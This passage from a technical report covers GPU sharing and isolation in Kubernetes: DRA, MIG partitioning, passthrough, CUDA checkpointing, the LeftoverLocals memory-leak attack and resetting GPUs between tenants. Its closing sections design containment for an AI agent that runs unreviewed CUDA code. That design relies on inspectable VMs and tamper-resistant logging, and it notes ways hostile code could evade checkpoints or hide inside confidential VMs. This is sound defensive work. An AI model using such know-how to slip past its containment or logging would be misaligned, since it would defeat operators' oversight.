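8. The plugin removes the MIG instance or returns the GPU to NVIDIA's driver, and the scheduler can allocate the hardware again.

The Kubernetes description of how the plugin prepares and returns devices includes no memory clearing or firmware check. An operator who needs those has to add them, along with the policy for the first step.

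### Device plugins and DRA

The older system uses device plugins. A plugin reports how many GPUs a machine has, a pod requests a number of them, and the scheduler subtracts that number from the total. The scheduler has no information about how much memory a GPU has or which MIG instance a pod will get. The system also can't determine whether adding a machine would help a waiting pod, because the software that adds and removes machines can't interpret these numbers (Red Hat, 2026).

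With DRA, users describe the device they need instead of giving a number. The driver on each machine publishes the machine's devices and their attributes, and an administrator defines classes of device. A user then submits a claim for a device from one of these classes, adding further conditions if necessary.

| | Device plugin | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| What a user requests | a number of devices | a class of device, with optional conditions such as model or memory |
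| What the scheduler knows | how many devices are left | each device's attributes and, if it is shareable, its remaining capacity |
| Where Kubernetes records the choice | no standard place | in the claim |
| MIG instances | created in advance | created in advance or, as an alpha feature, on request |
| Status | works on all supported versions | core stable since version 1.34 |

Kubernetes (2025) announced the stable version of Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) in September 2025, and administrators can't turn it off in version 1.35 or later. NVIDIA donated its DRA driver in March 2026 (Torkildsen and Fu, 2026). The two systems shouldn't manage the same GPUs, because each would track allocations separately and they might assign the same memory to different pods.

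An operator can enforce a policy with an admission check, which examines each request before Kubernetes accepts it. NVIDIA's driver has separate classes for whole GPUs, MIG instances and passthrough, so a rule could allow untrusted tenants only passthrough. The rule also has to cover old-style requests, in which a pod asks for a number of GPUs without submitting a claim. A feature that became stable in Kubernetes 1.37 gives these pods DRA devices (Kubernetes, 2026), so a rule that examines only users' claims could miss them.

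DRA can also divide a GPU's memory among several claims, a beta feature that has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.36. But an article from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes (CNCF, 2026) warns that DRA only tracks the memory it assigns and doesn't enforce limits, so a container with a claim for 8 GB can allocate 20 GB. HAMi, a GPU-sharing project, adds a limit by intercepting CUDA calls with a library loaded into the container. The article, written by a HAMi contributor, acknowledges that a program can bypass this library, so tenants who might attack each other need hardware partitions.

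### Creating MIG instances on request

NVIDIA's DRA driver can create a MIG instance after a user requests it. When the driver's plugin starts, it advertises every instance that each GPU could hold, in every valid position, although none exists yet. It also publishes counters for each GPU's compute and memory slices and lists what each possible instance would use, so the scheduler can't allocate two that overlap. For example, if an 80 GB H100 has two `3g.40gb` instances, the counters show no free memory, so the scheduler rejects a request for a `1g.10gb` instance on that GPU.

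The plugin creates the chosen instance while it prepares the pod and removes it when the claim ends. It keeps a record on the machine's disk, so it can also remove instances left over from a crash.

The feature is still alpha, and Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* lists several restrictions:

- An A100 must already be in MIG mode when the driver starts, because changing the mode requires a GPU reset. Hopper and later GPUs can change it on request.
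- When the plugin starts, it destroys any MIG instance that it didn't create.
- An operator can't enable the feature together with VFIO passthrough, the driver's health checks or MPS.
- It doesn't work on vGPUs.

Sources differ on whether the whole GPU has to be idle before an operator can repartition it. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with MIG* describes an older tool, MIG Manager, which requires the operator to stop all work on the GPU and sometimes restart the machine. But the hardware lets an operator replace an idle `3g` instance with a `2g` and a `1g` while the `4g` instance beside it stays in place, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025). Creating instances on request should therefore disturb other tenants less than MIG Manager does.

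It should also be faster. *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) found that MIG Manager took 100 to 120 seconds to reconfigure a GPU, from the request until the system was ready. Saving and reloading the state of the small models tested added a few seconds each, as did deleting and recreating the pods. The paper cites earlier reports that reconfiguration takes seconds to tens of seconds, so the management software probably accounts for much of the delay.

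### Moving a GPU into a virtual machine

The same DRA driver can move a GPU from NVIDIA's host driver to `vfio-pci` when a virtual machine requests it, and move it back afterwards. This is also an alpha feature. If the server has NVSwitches and the operator has turned on partitioning, the plugin activates the right NVLink partition first.

The move fails if any process on the host still has the GPU's device file open, and the virtual machine then waits until the request times out. That process often belongs to a monitoring service rather than a tenant. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* recommends disabling such services or configuring them to release the GPU.

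The driver also has a race condition because it initially advertises each GPU twice, once for containers and once for passthrough. If the scheduler allocates both entries before the plugin has prepared either, the first preparation succeeds and the second fails. This wastes time but doesn't give one GPU to two tenants. Operators can avoid the race by using separate machines for containers and virtual machines.

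NRP, a research-computing platform, tells its operators that a machine's GPUs become available to containers again "after a few minutes". This is guidance, not a measurement, and it includes restarting both the driver and NVIDIA's management software. A platform that needs to start jobs within seconds should keep some GPUs in each state instead of switching them for every request.

### Taking a GPU back

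Kubernetes can taint a device to keep new pods off it, and can also remove pods already using it. Device taints became stable in version 1.37. But a pod can stay if its claim tolerates the taint, and users write their own claims, so an operator who relies on taints to remove untrusted code should reject claims with unexpected tolerations.

Removing a pod ends its programs. This is the only sure way to take the GPU away, because changing the device rules doesn't close files a program has already opened, but it also destroys the programs' work. The kernel can pause an ordinary program and let another use the CPU by saving a few registers. But a CUDA program may have tens of gigabytes in GPU memory, along with contexts, queues and mappings that only the driver can recreate.

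CUDA checkpointing saves this state. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, combined NVIDIA's `cuda-checkpoint` tool with CRIU, an open-source program that saves and restores Linux processes:

1. The tool blocks new CUDA calls and waits for current operations to finish.
2. NVIDIA's driver copies the GPU state into main memory and releases the GPU.
3. CRIU saves the whole process to disk.
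4. Later, CRIU restores the process, and the driver copies the state back to a GPU.
5. The tool unblocks CUDA calls, and the program continues.

The researchers measured these times while training two language models on one GPU:

| Model | GPU memory in use | GPU | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 GB | H100 | 77.4 seconds | 38.8 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 GB | A100 | 146.4 seconds | 98.9 seconds |
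| GPT-2 XL | 58 GB | H100 | 88.8 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL | 58 GB | A100 | 130.8 seconds | 145.1 seconds |

The operator gets the GPU back sooner than these totals suggest. For GPT-2 XL on the H100, blocking the calls took about half a second and copying the state to main memory took 28 seconds. Most of the remaining minute was spent writing to a hard disk, and another job could have used the GPU during that time. If the saved state fits in main memory, the operator can skip the disk. Restoring GPT-2 XL from main memory took only 11 seconds.

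A checkpointed program can resume only on a machine with the same type and number of GPUs, in the same order. In early 2025, checkpointing also didn't work with NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most large training jobs use to exchange data between GPUs.

Checkpointing is less useful against a hostile program. CRIUgpu waits 10 seconds by default for current operations to finish, then abandons the checkpoint and lets the program continue. A program could probably avoid a checkpoint by keeping an operation running. With passthrough, the driver is in the guest, so the host can't start a checkpoint without the guest's cooperation. In both cases, the operator can still end the process or the virtual machine, but its work is lost.

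### LeftoverLocals

A program's data can remain on a GPU after the program ends. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) showed that some GPUs didn't clear their local memory, a small, fast memory inside the compute units, between programs. A program could read what another user's program had left there, even if the two ran in different containers.

The attacker needed to run GPU programs on the same machine as the victim but didn't need special privileges. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the attacker's GPU kernel recovered about 5.5 MB. While the victim used a 7-billion-parameter language model, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's reply apart from a few wrong, missing or repeated words.

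The conditions of the demonstration favoured the attacker. The victim used a public model, so the attacker could obtain the weights elsewhere and needed to steal only a small amount of data for each word. The researchers also replaced the model software's matrix multiplication with a more typical version that kept the necessary data in local memory. But the underlying leak didn't depend on that change, and a victim would have had almost no way to notice the leak.

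| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| AMD | optional protection, released from May 2024 |
| Apple | fixed in A17 and M3 processors; an M2 laptop was still vulnerable in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | fixed in a driver release of December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | told the researchers that their GPUs were not affected |

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the protection as a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. It's off by default because it slows down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. The fix for leaks between virtual machines on the MI210, a data-centre GPU, is dated June 2025, 17 months after Trail of Bits published its findings. Operators who share AMD GPUs need a new enough driver and must also turn the mode on to get this protection.

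### Preparing a GPU for the next tenant

Clearing the main GPU memory would not have stopped LeftoverLocals, because the leaked data was in the GPU's local memory. A full reset is safer, especially after passthrough, but it stops everything on the GPU, so an operator can't use it to clean one MIG instance while other tenants are working. In that case, the driver and hardware have to clear whatever the instance's previous user left behind.

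A reset also doesn't undo changes to firmware in the GPU's flash memory. On GPUs that support attestation, the operator can use attestation to check the firmware after the reset. The operator should also check the error record for the GPU's DRAM, because a Rowhammer attack can permanently use up spare rows.

The operator can also taint the GPU in Kubernetes as soon as the tenant leaves, reset and check it, and remove the taint only if it passes. If a check fails, the GPU stays out of use without affecting the rest of the machine.

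### Three workloads on an eight-GPU server

Suppose that a company has a server with eight 80 GB H100s, NVSwitches and a CPU that supports Intel TDX. It wants to run an AI agent that writes and executes its own CUDA code, a small internal inference job, and a service based on another company's proprietary model. The model fits on one GPU. These grants would suit them:

| Workload | Grant | Main remaining risks |
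|---|---|---|
| agent with unknown CUDA code | GPU 0, by passthrough to its own virtual machine, with CC mode off | flaws in the virtual machine monitor or GPU firmware |
| internal inference | a `3g.40gb` MIG instance on GPU 1, in a container | flaws in the host's driver; timing leaks between instances |
| service with proprietary weights | GPU 2, in CC mode, in a confidential VM | flaws in the service itself; physical attacks on the CPU's memory |

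Nobody can review the agent's code before it runs, so the agent gets a whole GPU by passthrough, which keeps its ioctls away from the host's driver. The operator should put that GPU in its own NVSwitch partition and reset it before anyone else uses it. Network rules matter just as much, because isolating the GPU doesn't stop the agent from attacking other companies' servers.

The inference job runs an image that the company built, so running it in a container is a reasonable risk. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights needs 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB, which leaves about 24 GB of the instance for the prompts and answers in progress. Red Hat (2026) also suggests this size of instance for Llama 8B. The other half of GPU 1 should go to the same company's jobs, because a job on another instance can detect when the model launches GPU kernels. The operator has to create the MIG instances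 in advance, because the DRA driver can't create them on request on a machine that also offers passthrough.

The service needs CC mode, with key release after attestation, because the model's owner doesn't want the server's operator to copy the weights. If the model needed two H100s, the service would need the whole server or newer Blackwell GPUs, because Hopper supports confidential VMs with either one GPU or all eight.

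Even with one GPU, it may be better to run the service on another server. NVIDIA's template for confidential containers requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential computing (CC) mode, which rules out the other two grants on that server. Separate servers would also prevent the agent from using delays in shared main memory to estimate the length of the service's answers.

### Who should get the trusted tier

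CC mode protects the service's weights by hiding the virtual machine's memory from the host, but it would also hide malicious code. If the agent behaves suspiciously in an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can pause the machine, copy its memory and examine the copy. In CC mode, that copy would be encrypted, so the agent would be harder to investigate and the host would be no safer.

A platform should therefore reserve its trusted tier for code that someone has reviewed and that has secrets to protect. It can enforce the review requirement through attestation, by releasing keys only to images on the approved list. Kata Containers has separate GPU settings for virtual machines with and without a TEE, so a platform can offer both tiers and choose between them by policy.

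The rule is harder to apply in a public cloud, where the customer may have reviewed the code but the provider hasn't. The provider then has to treat the confidential VM as untrusted and put an outer sandbox around it. It can run the virtual machine monitor as an unprivileged user, filter the monitor's system calls, limit the VM's use of the CPU and disk, and restrict its network connections. None of these controls requires access to the VM's memory. But if the traffic is encrypted, the provider can see only its destination and volume.

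Logging inside the guest can provide more detail if the customer agrees to it. The approved image includes a logger that records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. Because the logger is part of the measured image, attestation shows that it was there when the VM started. It should send each record to an outside server immediately. Someone who later takes over the guest's kernel can falsify or stop new records but can't change those already sent. The operator can shut down the VM if records are missing. The customer and the operator also need to agree on what the logger records, since a log that contains prompts would reveal some of the data that CC mode is meant to protect.

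An inner sandbox can make the logger harder to disable by running less trusted code without administrator rights. NVIDIA's OpenShell already uses a similar design. It puts a supervisor inside every sandbox, including those in virtual machines, to start the agent, apply the policy and route network traffic through a proxy. In a confidential VM, the supervisor would have to be part of the approved image.

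It's simpler to keep unknown code and secrets in different virtual machines. If the agent in the example needs the proprietary model, it can send prompts to the service over the network. The agent never has access to the weights, and the operator can still inspect everything in the agent's virtual machine.
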